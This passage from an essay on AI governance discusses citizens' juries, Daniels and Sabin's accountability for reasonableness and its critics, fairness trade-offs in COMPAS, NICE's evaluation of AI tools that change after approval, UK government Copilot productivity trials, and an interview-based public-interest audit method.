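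In Switzerland the main expert came from the EPFL AI Center itself, and the members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as one example. That request may well have been right. The members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they couldn't easily have noticed if evidence had been left out.

Organisers can correct much of this. An independent panel can check the materials, as in England, and members can choose their own topics, as in Switzerland. Jurors also resist, as when members of the Citizens Council threw out the facilitators on the second day of its first meeting to work out among themselves what NICE wanted from them.

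For an AI project, the most useful safeguard would be a charge that names the alternatives and lets the jury reject the project. Under such a charge, the Brussels jurors could have chosen between an AI system, fixed rules written by officials, and power cuts that rotate between districts. They might still have picked the AI, and that choice would have been some evidence that it was worth having.

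### Agreement and dissent

A group that has to agree may drop whatever its members dispute. Pop Stefanija and Heyman think aiming for consensus narrowed the discussion in Brussels. When the jurors had to choose between households, they came close to concluding that some dilemmas are too complex for an AI system to resolve. The jury's seven principles don't include this doubt, although it may be the most useful thing the jurors learned.

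Minorities can lose most from this pressure. Researchers who observed the early Citizens Council meetings found that its four black and minority ethnic members spoke much less than the average member. At one meeting, most of the group clapped when a member complained that people bring up ethnicity and disability "when it suits them", and the discussion moved on. A group that makes up 5% of the population will also have no members on a randomly drawn jury of 18 about four times in ten. A Dutch jury might therefore have approved SyRI, the fraud-detection system, because few jurors would have lived in the neighbourhoods it searched.

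The method doesn't require consensus, however. The English jurors voted in secret and gave their own reasons. The Citizens Council published its disagreements, and NICE's *Departing from the threshold* records that two of 29 members thought NICE should never go above its cost-effectiveness threshold. A published minority view gives the losing side something to cite if the decision turns out badly. The Swiss report lists the final proposals without vote counts, so readers can't tell whether the levy on AI providers had 39 supporters or 21. Organisers can also seek out the people a project would affect most, though a group chosen this way no longer resembles the population.

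### Verdicts that nobody has to follow

Of the three exercises on AI, only the English juries visibly affected policy, and their effect was on guidance. NICE could set aside a vote of 21 to 6. A sponsor that is free to ignore a jury can cite the verdicts it likes as proof of public support and leave out the others. Culyer recalled that the Council was most welcome when it agreed with the board, which suggests that this can happen without bad faith.

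A binding verdict would have its own problems, because the jury disbands after its last session and nobody could hold 40 volunteers responsible for a failed project. A minister can reasonably insist that juries should only advise.

Governments can make a citizens' jury's advice harder to ignore. Ireland set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, and its government has to respond officially in parliament to each of the assembly's reports. By April 2019 the government had responded on three of the first five topics. One was abortion. The assembly had recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban, which it had no power to do itself, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

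A public body that commissioned a jury on a fraud-detection model could make a similar promise before the jury met, agreeing to reply within three months and to give a reason for each recommendation it rejected. Neither the Brussels jurors nor the Swiss members had such a promise.

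## The case for fair procedure: accountability for reasonableness

A government that promises to answer a jury's recommendations with reasons has accepted a procedural rule that would be just as useful if a ministry or an expert committee were making the decision. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin built rules like this into a theory of legitimate decisions that they called accountability for reasonableness.

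Daniels and Sabin started from a problem in American health insurance. Insurers and managed care organisations, which pay for patients' treatment and control what they get, were refusing to cover some treatments. Doctors and patients often believed that the companies cared only about money. Many refusals must have been sensible, since no insurer can pay for everything, but a patient who gets no explanation can't tell a sensible refusal from one motivated by greed. The companies also couldn't claim, as a minister can, that voters had chosen them to decide. Daniels and Sabin asked why a patient should accept such a company's authority, and when she would have good enough reason to accept its refusals as fair.

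### From disagreement to procedure

The argument begins with the claim that health care is special. Illness limits what people can do with their lives, so a society that cares about opportunity should give everyone access to treatment. But people also need schools and jobs, and even the richest country can't pay for every treatment that would help someone, so somebody has to set limits.

It is hard to agree on principles for setting healthcare priorities. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, notes that some countries appointed national commissions to develop such principles, and cites a critic who found the results too general and unclear in practice. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, lists three questions that Daniels thinks no available principle can answer. How much priority should the sickest patients get if treating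 others would produce more health? When should small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few? Should everyone have some chance of getting a scarce treatment, or should it go to the patients it would help most?

Two people can both believe in equal opportunity and answer all three differently. Neither has to be selfish or badly informed, so more evidence won't bring them together. They may still agree on how to reach a decision. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) illustrates this with a criminal trial. Someone who thinks the defendant was guilty can accept an acquittal as legitimate, because the court had the authority to decide and the trial was fair.

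Daniels thinks that rationing often has no independent standard for judging whether a result is right. A trial does have one, because the defendant either did it or didn't, and even a fair court can get this wrong. For rationing, Daniels borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which the result of a fair process counts as fair because the process was fair, as with an honest lottery.

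Under the theory, decision-makers develop their reasons over time as they face real cases, much as judges build up case law, so no one has to write down all the principles in advance. An insurer that pays for one patient's expensive treatment has to explain why when it refuses to pay for a similar one.

### The four conditions

A process must meet four conditions to be fair. The examples below are about an invented insurer that refuses to pay for a new cancer drug.

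1. Publicity. The decision and the reasons for it must be publicly accessible. The insurer meets this condition if it publishes its reason, which is that the drug extended life by only two weeks in the main trial. It fails if patients get a letter that says only "not covered".
2. Relevance. The reasons must rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting the varied needs of the people covered, within limited resources. Fair-minded people are those who look for terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another. The weak trial result is a relevant reason. A wish to raise the share price before the end of the year is not.
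3. Revision and appeals. People must be able to challenge the decision, and there must be a way to change it in the light of new evidence or arguments. The insurer meets this condition if a doctor can send a later trial to somebody with the power to reverse the refusal. It fails if it has a complaints line but no way to reopen a case.
4. Enforcement. Either voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the insurer meets the other three conditions. A regulator that can order the insurer to publish its reasons would be enough. If the insurer can stop publishing them whenever they become embarrassing, it fails.

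These conditions don't identify who should decide. A company, a ministry, an expert body or a jury could meet them or fail to. Badano notes that Daniels usually presents NICE as a successful application of the theory's main ideas.

### How health systems measure up

Researchers have used the theory mostly to assess how far real decisions fall short of it. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* (Waithaka, Tsofa and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 studies of how regional health authorities in Canada, Kenya, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and Zambia chose their priorities. Twelve of the studies judged the authorities against accountability for reasonableness, and hardly any of the 12 found an authority that met its conditions.

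In *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*, Reeleder, Martin and colleagues (2005) asked the chief executives of all 160 Ontario hospitals to rate themselves against the same conditions on a five-point scale. The chief executives of 86 hospitals, or people they chose, replied. The table counts a four or five as a good rating.

| Condition | Regional studies that found it met (Waithaka and colleagues) | Ontario hospital leaders who gave their hospital a good rating (Reeleder and colleagues) |
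|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 of 12 | 75.0% |
| Publicity | 1 of 12 | 56.0% |
| Revision and appeals | 1 of 12 | 56.6% |
| Enforcement | 0 of 12 | 39.5% |

The two columns measure different institutions, so the gap between them doesn't directly test the chief executives' honesty. But the chief executives rated their own work, while outside researchers rated the regional authorities. Both groups rated relevance highest and enforcement lowest, and without enforcement the other three conditions are only good intentions.

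The failures Waithaka and colleagues describe are mostly mundane. English authorities told family doctors and patients about their policies, sometimes in leaflets, but never gave the reasons. Planners in Malindi, Kenya, didn't think a tetanus campaign was a priority, but they put it in their annual plan because donors wanted to fund it. In Mbarali, Tanzania, the committees that were supposed to speak for residents had stopped working because there was no money to pay their members, and the public didn't know it could appeal decisions. Calgary's health managers had few opportunities to revisit a budget once they had settled it. Two earlier studies of intensive-care units also found weaknesses in publicity and appeals, according to *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit*.

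These scores reflect ordinary health planning more than the theory, since some of the authorities had not yet tried to follow it. The evidence is also thinner than the number of studies suggests. The eight African studies in the review cover only three districts, and four of the studies are from Mbarali. Two studies considered whether patients ended up better off, and neither found that they did, though Waithaka and colleagues think such effects would take a long time to appear.

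People who would have to use the theory seem to like it. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* (Mshana, Shemilu and colleagues, 2007) describes six workshops held in 2005 with 116 participants, including district planners, ministry staff, church groups and patients. One respected community member called it "an eye opener" to learn that people like him or her could help set priorities. A representative of people living with HIV had heard that antiretroviral drugs were available at the regional hospital, but had no clear information on how patients could get them.

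Some participants also worried that they would be too intimidated to speak, or that wider consultation would cost more than the district could justify. A senior nurse wondered how planners could explain their reasons to a community while some influential person was making promises. Planners at the workshops welcomed the idea, but people promoting the theory ran the workshops, and nobody had yet tried it in those districts.

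### Who counts as fair-minded

Critics have concentrated on the relevance condition. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Pak-Hang Wong names Friedman, Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen, Ford, and Badano among them, and reports the complaint that Daniels and Sabin never properly define fair-minded people. Daniels and Sabin compare such people with footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a good game.

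This could make the argument circular. If relevant reasons are those that fair-minded people accept, and we recognise fair-minded people by the reasons they accept, then a committee can dismiss any critic as unreasonable. Suppose a patient objects that cost should play no part in medical decisions. The comparison with football doesn't help the committee tell whether she is raising a relevant objection or refusing to play the game.

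Daniels can avoid this problem because he defines fair-minded people by what they are looking for, not by what they conclude. The patient is fair-minded if she would accept her own rule when it goes against her, for example when paying for her drug closes a clinic she uses. People's motives are hard to see, but a committee can at least ask whether it could give a particular reason to the person who loses, which rules out citing the insurer's share price.

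The test may still exclude too little. Annette Rid objected that the relevance condition is unclear and has little effect. In *Just health*, Daniels replied to her and other critics that he doesn't expect consensus on the relevant reasons, so some disputes may have to end in a vote. He and Sabin want people to deliberate before voting, because a vote alone simply adds up preferences. Deliberation is meant to let even the losers see that the winners had relevant reasons.

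That is a sensible reply, but it is also a concession, because in this version of the theory the relevance condition only rules out bad reasons, and a majority chooses among the good ones.

### Too many good reasons

Badano argues that this leaves room for powerful groups to get their way unnoticed. Almost any consideration has some relevance to meeting health needs with limited money. NICE's committees could already weigh cost-effectiveness against the severity of a disease, how innovative a drug is, and whether patients are children, disadvantaged or near the end of life. No rule fixes the weights, so members have to rely on intuitions that they can't fully explain to people who don't share them.

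In 2005, English local health authorities came under pressure to pay for the drug Herceptin for early-stage breast cancer. The European regulator had not yet received the information it needed to judge the drug's safety for these patients, and NICE had not assessed the drug's value. Newspapers attacked the delay, a patient group marched on Downing Street, and the health secretary met the staff of one authority that had refused to pay, which then reversed its decision. An authority that gave in to the campaign would not have admitted it, but could have said that it gave great weight to the severity of cancer, which is a relevant reason.

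Badano accepts that published reasons and appeals make this harder to get away with. An authority that gives severity great weight for Herceptin has to explain why severity gets less weight for the next drug, which may have no campaign behind it. But this safeguard works slowly, and only if somebody keeps comparing the decisions.

Badano would replace the relevance condition with one he calls full acceptability and keep the other three. Decision-makers would have to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. Reasonable people, in this sense, are those who want decisions that others with the same aim can accept. Since every decision about scarce resources has losers, decision-makers would choose the option that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable.

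Suppose a health service can afford only one of two drugs. The first would give one patient ten more years of life, and the second would give 100 patients two more months each. The second produces more health in total, nearly 17 years compared with ten. Under full acceptability, decision-makers compare the patients one pair at a time. The single patient would lose ten years and each of the others would lose only two months, so she has the strongest complaint and gets her drug.

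This would settle many cases that accountability for reasonableness leaves open, by taking a side in one of the disputes that led Daniels to give up on principles. Somebody who thinks 17 years of health are better than ten will not find the result acceptable. Badano points out that philosophers who favour comparing individuals have ways of letting large numbers count in some cases, but he leaves open whether these are enough.

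### When a fair process gives an unjust result

A committee could publish its reasons for refusing to fund any treatment for a rare disease, hear the patients' appeals and stick to its decision. If the fair process defines the fair result, the patients can't call the refusal unjust unless the committee skipped a step.

Defenders answer that Daniels and Sabin do limit what a fair procedure can decide. Decision-makers must obey general requirements of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, and patients can enforce some of these in court. According to a review of *Just Caring* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Leonard Fleck argues that some principles of justice work like a constitution, which democratic deliberation about rationing must not violate. One of them is that decisions should aim to protect fair equality of opportunity. This principle rules out some rationing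 decisions, and deliberation chooses among the rest.

Nyrup adds that if a procedure keeps producing abhorrent results, we have reason to doubt its legitimacy. This seems right, but it means that people can recognise an abhorrent result without consulting the procedure. Some independent standard of justice must therefore exist, even if it is too coarse for choosing between two reasonable ways of spending a health budget. The theory is most convincing as an account of how to decide within the limits set by rights and basic justice, such as the one the Dutch court enforced when it stopped SyRI.

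### Whether the public has to take part

In the version of the relevance condition that Wong quotes, Daniels calls including a broad range of affected people "an obvious device" for testing whether reasons are relevant, but he doesn't require it. A committee of economists who thought hard about everybody's concerns could therefore satisfy the theory without meeting anyone affected.

People who apply the theory usually treat participation as compulsory. Mshana and colleagues write that only the full range of stakeholders can bring the full range of relevant reasons. Waithaka and colleagues found that not involving communities was one of the main reasons authorities failed on relevance, so a reader who held strictly to Daniels's wording might have passed more than three of the 12. Nyrup reports that some ethicists want to add inclusiveness and empowerment to the conditions. Everyone affected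 would then have a say, and the organisers would have to make up for differences in knowledge and power.

One argument for leaving participation optional is that it costs money that a poor district may not have, as Mbarali's idle committees show. Another is that the people who turn up may be the best organised. The patient groups that campaigned for Herceptin wanted much the same thing as its manufacturer, and giving them seats on a committee would not obviously have made the committee fairer.

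But a committee can't weigh a concern it hasn't thought of, and the people affected are the most likely to raise it. The number of lay members also matters. Daniels drew this lesson from a Canadian study in which the one lay member of a committee on heart treatments was less effective than the three lay members of a committee on cancer.

### Choosing between measures of fairness

Wong applies the theory, which comes from health care, to algorithms that judge people. The main example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high score. Its maker, Northpointe, denied that it was biased, pointing out that defendants with the same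 score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race.

Both statements can be true at once. For example, a tool could label people in two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 70% of the people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk reoffend, so each label means the same thing in both groups. Each group has 1,000 people, but 500 reoffend in the first and 300 in the second.

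For these numbers to hold, the tool must label 600 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high-risk. The 600 include 180 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 36%. The 200 include 60 of the 700 people in the second group who don't reoffend, or about 9%. People who don't reoffend are therefore about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

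Better programming couldn't fix this, because mathematicians have proved that when the groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy both measures except in unrealistic cases, such as a tool that never makes a mistake. Someone therefore has to choose between them. Wong notes that the two measures tend to suit different people. Judges care whether a high-risk label is reliable, while defendants care about the chance of getting one by mistake. Meeting some measures of fairness also makes the tool less accurate overall, which could put the public at greater risk of crime.

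Wong concludes that the choice is political and that it resembles rationing. In both cases it is impossible to satisfy all the reasonable claims, no agreed principle ranks them, and somebody has to decide anyway. The four conditions, in Wong's adapted form, would work as follows:

- Developers publish the measure they chose and their reasons. They also explain in plain language whom it will help and harm, and if they can't, the use of the algorithm is illegitimate.
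- Badano's full acceptability replaces relevance. Developers choose the measure that is most acceptable to the people who like it least, with particular attention to the most vulnerable.
- People can challenge the choice, and developers revisit it as research advances.
- Public agencies enforce the other three conditions on private companies.

Northpointe met part of the first requirement when it explained its measure after ProPublica's criticism. Wong doesn't say which measure would be chosen for COMPAS. Full acceptability seems to favour the defendants whom the tool wrongly labels as dangerous, but anyone a released defendant later harmed would also have a strong complaint.

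Wong contrasts this process with a technical proposal in which researchers ask people online to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm may fairly use. The vote is open to the public, but nobody has to give a reason or respond to anyone else's. Wong thinks this misses the point, because people show respect for those who disagree by exchanging reasons with them.

However, Wong sets aside whether a court should use such a tool at all. Wong assumes that some uses of algorithms are acceptable and asks how to make them fair. A court could follow Wong's procedure perfectly and pick the best available measure of fairness for a tool that was not worth using.

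### Public reason

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, begins with a customer whose bank used an automated score to refuse her a loan. The bank is accountable to her if it has to justify the score and may face a penalty if she finds the justification inadequate. But somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, while the customer's standards could let her block even an accurate and responsible system because she doesn't believe in statistics.

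Binns's answer is public reason, the idea that people who exercise power over others should justify it by principles that all reasonable people can share. The bank can appeal to the accuracy of its data, its error rates and the steps it took against discrimination, but not to divine providence, since many customers don't believe in it. A customer's complaint has to meet the same standard. In Binns's example, if a new scoring system removes the advantage a tenant used to have with landlords because of his religion, he has no complaint that others need to accept.

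Public reason and the relevance condition are related ideas, and both raise the problem of deciding who is reasonable. Binns leaves the content of the shared principles to further reflection among equal citizens. The main difference is that Binns offers a test for a justification, whereas Daniels and Sabin describe a process for producing and contesting one. The bank's customer would need both, because she could use the test to see that the bank's reasons are bad, but she couldn't do anything about it without an appeal.

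Binns's test can also cover the question that Wong sets aside. If a decision-maker can only explain an answer by saying that a neural network produced it, Binns thinks we may decide the justification fails by default. Binns cites the argument that some systems are too complex to account for and perhaps shouldn't be built. Binns also thinks governments may rightly face stricter demands than private companies. People don't expect a dating service to justify matching them by sex, for example. An AI company could use this point to argue that it owes the public less explanation than a ministry does.

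### What changes when the decision concerns an AI project

Daniels and Sabin wrote for organisations that pay for the health care of a known group of people from limited funds. Nyrup warns against simply transferring their theory to digital health, and many AI projects differ even more from the setting it was written for.

Accountability for reasonableness suits some projects well. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments wanted contact-tracing apps to send data to a central database for research, and privacy and security experts objected. Nyrup explains why neither individual consent nor a simple majority could settle this. The app worked only if enough people used it, so one person's refusal should not have deprived everyone else of its benefits. But a majority could have ignored people with good reason to fear surveillance, like the gay activists who resisted the reporting of HIV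 infections by name in the 1980s. A health agency making this choice could have followed the four conditions much as an insurer would. A welfare agency that wants to buy a fraud-detection model could also follow them, because it has a budget, a known group of claimants and a legal duty towards them.

The data-centre campus at Blyth is a harder case, and a general-purpose model is harder still. Private investors pay for both, so refusing one wouldn't free money for other people, whereas refusing a drug does.

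A fixed budget may matter less than it seems, however. American insurers in the 1990s generally judged new treatments one at a time, without ranking them against each other. *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* later applied the four conditions to one hospital's decision to adopt a new treatment. That decision is fairly similar to deciding whether to approve one AI project.

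The lack of a defined population is a harder problem. An insurer knows who its members are, so it knows who should hear its reasons and who can appeal. Some theorists of democracy hold that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. For Blyth, that could mean the town, everyone who pays for electricity, or the whole country. For a general-purpose model, it could mean nearly everyone alive, which is more people than any appeals panel could hear.

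The most serious difference is that a developer has no duty to serve anybody in particular. The relevance condition works in health care because everyone involved is supposed to share the goal of meeting patients' needs fairly, which makes the insurer's share price irrelevant. A company that builds a data centre may properly want to make money and its neighbours may want quiet, but they haven't agreed on a shared goal.

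Health systems can't avoid setting limits, because the money runs out whether or not anyone makes a decision. This is a large part of why a patient should accept the result of a fair process even when it goes against her. But a town can decline a data centre, so someone who opposes it can reasonably ask why she should accept any process that might impose it on her.

These differences weaken the case for publicity least, because it depends only on a decision affecting people. Daniels writes that there must be "no secrets where justice is involved". That rule is too strong for something like the NSA's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but Wong's plain-language account of who gains and who loses would be useful for almost any project.

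The revision and appeals condition also applies to AI projects, with two changes. In health care, the person who appeals is usually someone who was denied a treatment. The people with most reason to challenge an AI project are often those who never asked for it, so they need a right to appeal approvals as well as refusals. Appeals also have to come earlier. An insurer that wrongly refuses a drug can start paying for it the next year, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has let the public download it.

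The enforcement condition still applies to AI and becomes more important. Daniels and Sabin allow voluntary regulation, but a developer that volunteers to publish its reasons can stop when a rival gets ahead. Nyrup suggests that legislators could require technology companies to set up decision-making bodies that meet the four conditions. This would let a legislature act without first settling how to weigh privacy against medical research. But each company's body would still be judging that company's own projects, so an outside enforcer would need to be able to do more than check that the body had met and taken minutes.

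The relevance condition can't apply in its original form, because there is no shared goal to judge reasons against. A developer can supply one by claiming that its project serves the public interest. If the company at Blyth asks for planning permission because the campus will benefit the country, the relevant reasons are those that bear on whether it will. Profit is a good reason for the investors to build, but not a reason for the public to agree. A developer that never claims any public benefit doesn't have to meet this condition, but it has also given nobody a reason to grant it special treatment.

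Nyrup proposes a further condition that would help here, requiring decision-makers to ask whether a technology addresses the right problem and whether it is an appropriate solution at all. For a data centre, they would ask what else the town could do with the land and the electricity. Two fair-minded people could still agree that jobs, a domestic AI industry and higher electricity bills are all relevant, but disagree about whether to build it. Daniels would settle that disagreement by a vote.

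## Can the benefit of an AI project be measured?

People voting on the Blyth data centre would want to know how many of the promised jobs will appear and how much their electricity bills will rise. A body like NICE would need such facts even more, because its authority rests on evidence. Anyone who wants such a body to judge AI projects must therefore believe that their benefits can be measured, at least roughly.

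Some sceptics think the benefits of an AI project are too diffuse to measure. A general-purpose model might save millions of people a few minutes each in thousands of ways, and nobody could add them up. Others think measurement comes too late, because by the time researchers publish a trial, people are using a newer product or the data centre has already been built. Medicine is a good place to test these doubts, since health economists have had decades of practice at measuring benefit.

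### A product that changes after its assessment

Hill and colleagues think existing methods work well for some medical AI. NICE commissioned their February 2026 report but need not follow it. Their example is a program that a hospital installs on its own computers to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. It answers one yes-or-no question and its maker seldom updates it, so the evidence about it will probably stay valid.

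They use the term "frontier AI", which elsewhere usually means the most capable models, for products that behave more like a service, such as the AI assistant inside a hospital's patient records. Apart from its maker's model updates, the assistant changes when someone edits its standing instructions, gives it different documents to draw on, adjusts its safety controls or shows its answers at a different point in a doctor's work. Hospitals may make some of these changes themselves, and the version number can stay the same.

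This can change the result of an assessment, as the hypothetical triage tool shows. For an extra £600,000, it helped nurses spot ten serious infections sooner among 10,000 patients, which gained 20 QALYs (years of life in full health) at £30,000 each. Suppose the maker then updates the tool so that it flags more patients as urgent. Nurses start to ignore some of the warnings and spot only six infections sooner. The patients gain 12 QALYs instead of 20, and each one costs £50,000 (£600,000 ÷ 12).

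That is well above £35,000, the top of NICE's normal range. Even at £35,000 per QALY, the NHS could have bought about 17 QALYs elsewhere with the same money, so patients as a whole lose about five. But the product has the same name and price, and the guidance recommending it is still in force.

The update might even have improved the tool's results in a laboratory test, because a tool that flags more patients misses fewer infections. Hill and colleagues also find this gap between performance and benefit in AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Studies have found that scribes reduce paperwork, although doctors still have to check and edit the drafts. It is much less clear whether the time saved leads to shorter waits or better care, or only to less tired doctors. Hill and colleagues therefore want NICE to assess the staff and the software together.

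The tool's benefit could also fall from 20 QALYs to 12 without any update. If better-trained nurses caught four of the ten infections unaided, the tool would add only six. Evidence about any treatment becomes outdated as ordinary care improves, but frontier AI products are changing too. It can also become hard to identify what to compare the tool with. Canada's Drug Agency has noted that some clinicians already use general chatbots without their employer's approval. In their hospitals, care without AI may no longer exist, so the choice may be between informal and supervised use.

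A hospital would struggle to notice the tool's decline, even if it could count exactly how many infections the tool helped nurses catch sooner. If the tool still worked as well as ever, the expected count would be 10 among 10,000 patients, but chance alone would produce six or fewer in about one such group in eight. Among 100,000 patients, a fall from 100 to 60 would be unmistakable. Hospitals could therefore detect the decline, but only if they pooled their records and somebody kept looking.

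### Approving a version instead of a name

To keep its guidance tied to the version it assessed, as Hill and colleagues recommend, NICE would review a product again if there were a change in:

- what the maker claims the product is for
- the patients or the setting
- the product's role in care, or how much it does without a human check
- its connections to other systems, such as patient records
- its safety controls

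Evidence from everyday use could also trigger a review, for instance if a new safety problem appeared, the product worked worse for some group of patients, or costs clearly changed. The list might not cover the triage update, which only changed how readily the tool gives a warning. Evidence from use would still trigger a review, but only if hospitals had collected it.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, offers another remedy. In a "predetermined change control plan", a maker sets out which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what standard the product must still meet. The maker of the triage tool might have to promise that no update would raise the share of patients the tool flags by more than a fixed amount without a new trial.

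It is hard to decide how big a change must be to trigger a review. If every small edit does, makers have a reason to disguise their updates or make them silently. If only big changes do, a series of small ones can turn the product into something NICE never assessed. NICE's record on reviews isn't encouraging either. Its guidance often used to promise a review after a set period, but Hill and colleagues report that NICE relatively rarely carried one out.

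They think NICE could soon demand a better justification for the choice of comparator, but that tying guidance to versions would need piloting and change plans are a longer-term aim. NICE would also need to know which version it was approving, and a survey of generative AI products in development for health care found that many descriptions didn't specify which model the product used.

These remedies would cost money, because someone has to monitor each approved product for as long as people use it. The expense seems justified for a tool that sorts emergency patients, but probably not for one that books appointments.

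### Twenty-six minutes a day

Outside health care, the British government has made large claims for AI and has tested one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, several times. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In June 2025 the government publicised a trial in which officials said they had saved 26 minutes a day with it, and described the trial as part of an effort to save £45 billion by modernising the state.

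Most of that £45 billion has little to do with Copilot. The announcement, which Microsoft also published, mentions new government apps and the replacement of outdated computer systems. News in the Channel's *AI could save Civil Servants nearly 2 Weeks a Year* breaks the sum down into £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving work online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error, which is slightly more than the total. None of these figures shows how much depends on AI. According to Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025), Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that this was a "huge amount" to save when most spending goes on salaries and infrastructure.

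The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) estimated that Copilot saved its users an average of 26 minutes a day. Twelve public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 staff for the last three months of 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey that asked how much time they saved each day, with answers ranging from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators averaged the answers, using the middle of each range and counting the top one as 60 minutes. About one user in six had noticed no clear saving.

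Nobody timed the officials in this survey, so one who reported saving half an hour was guessing how long the work would have taken without Copilot. People who liked the tool may also have been more willing to answer.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives some idea of how reliable such guesses are. The department was one of the 12 bodies and had 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week and analysed 300 diaries. The evaluators also asked whether people had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it, and counted the time as lost if either answer was no. This reduced the average saving on a data analysis task from two hours to about 36 minutes, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

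The evaluators then watched 11 officials do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. But in Excel they took 25 minutes, compared with 21, and made more mistakes, although the diaries had shown that Copilot saved time on data analysis. So few people took part that their individual skills could explain the differences. Even so, the conflict between the Excel results and the diaries is a good reason not to rely on diaries alone.

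Microsoft's records for the department show an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes. That might be possible, since some people used Copilot to summarise long meetings, but it suggests that survey respondents used Copilot more than most licence holders.

Two other departments used stronger designs. At the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, DWP (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence, adjusting for their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random so that enthusiasts could not volunteer. After adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered, it estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a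 day, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

The estimates of time saved fell from 26 minutes to 19 and then to 12 as the designs became more careful. The trials also differed in staff and timing, so this doesn't prove that the more careful designs caused the fall. All three still relied on people's own reports of the time they had saved.

A claim about the NHS seems to have had much weaker support. In October 2025 the health department announced that Copilot saved staff 43 minutes a day, after a trial with more than 30,000 people. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* cites a report in the magazine Private Eye that the figure came from 86 case studies nominated by participating organisations. The evaluation, written by Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot installations, also included a saving of four hours a month,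 or about 12 minutes a day. If this account is right, the government had a figure close to HMRC's and publicised one more than three times as large.

### From minutes to public benefit

Saving officials' time cuts spending only if the government then employs fewer of them. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, so 16 people could do roughly the work of 17. If all 17 stay, the public benefits only if they do something useful with the time. Some officials in the business department said they spent it on more strategic work. Others went on training courses or took a lunchtime walk, and though a walk may be good for them, it doesn't help to save £45 billion.

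The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. Productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and the evaluators had collected little data on it, so this doesn't show that Copilot failed. They interviewed six colleagues without licences, and none had noticed any improvement.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has found the same problem across the public sector. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* reports that the institute found a "gulf" between measuring time saved and knowing whether services have become better or fairer. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports the institute's warning that productivity claims are already shaping policy and spending.

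The sceptics' complaint about lateness is also partly justified here. DWP published its findings in January 2026, ten months after the trial ended. By then it had given all its staff a free version of Copilot with fewer features.

### An audit without a verdict

Some other benefits are even harder to put a number on, such as those of a tool meant to make online debates fairer. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose assessing such projects by interview. Their procedure, the Impact-AI-method, includes all five requirements for public interest AI, which Züger helped to write. Züger's group developed it with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that audits companies' effects on society.

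The people running the project must agree to the audit. The auditors read the project's funding records and technical documents, talk to independent experts in its field and adapt their questions. They then hold at least four interviews covering 218 questions. Two are with a manager, about who makes decisions and how the project affects society, the environment and the economy. The other two are with a technical lead, about the model, its data and its energy use. The auditors also interview users or other people the project affects if they think it necessary.

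A central part of the audit is the project's theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the project is supposed to produce its benefit. For SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, the steps might have been that the system flags a household, inspectors visit it, they find fraud more often than they would elsewhere, and the state recovers more than it spends. Writing out the steps makes it easy to see that the third needs evidence.

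Finally, the auditors rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-colour scale from green to red. One criterion is whether there is convincing evidence that the project has achieved its goals. Others include whether users chose the system freely, whether affected people could influence its design, and whether the project has considered its energy use. The results appear as a matrix that people outside the project can read and debate.

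Züger and colleagues tested the method on a project at their own institute. When they submitted their paper, they had also audited two other projects, which they don't name, and planned to audit 15 in all. That is too few to show whether the ratings are consistent, or whether they change what projects do.

They refuse to issue a label or certificate, because they don't think public interest is "a status that can be verified". Like Bozeman, they think people have to work out what is in the public interest on each issue, through a fair process that includes those concerned. An auditor who certified a project would be claiming to settle a question that the public should decide. The audit can give people better material for their argument.

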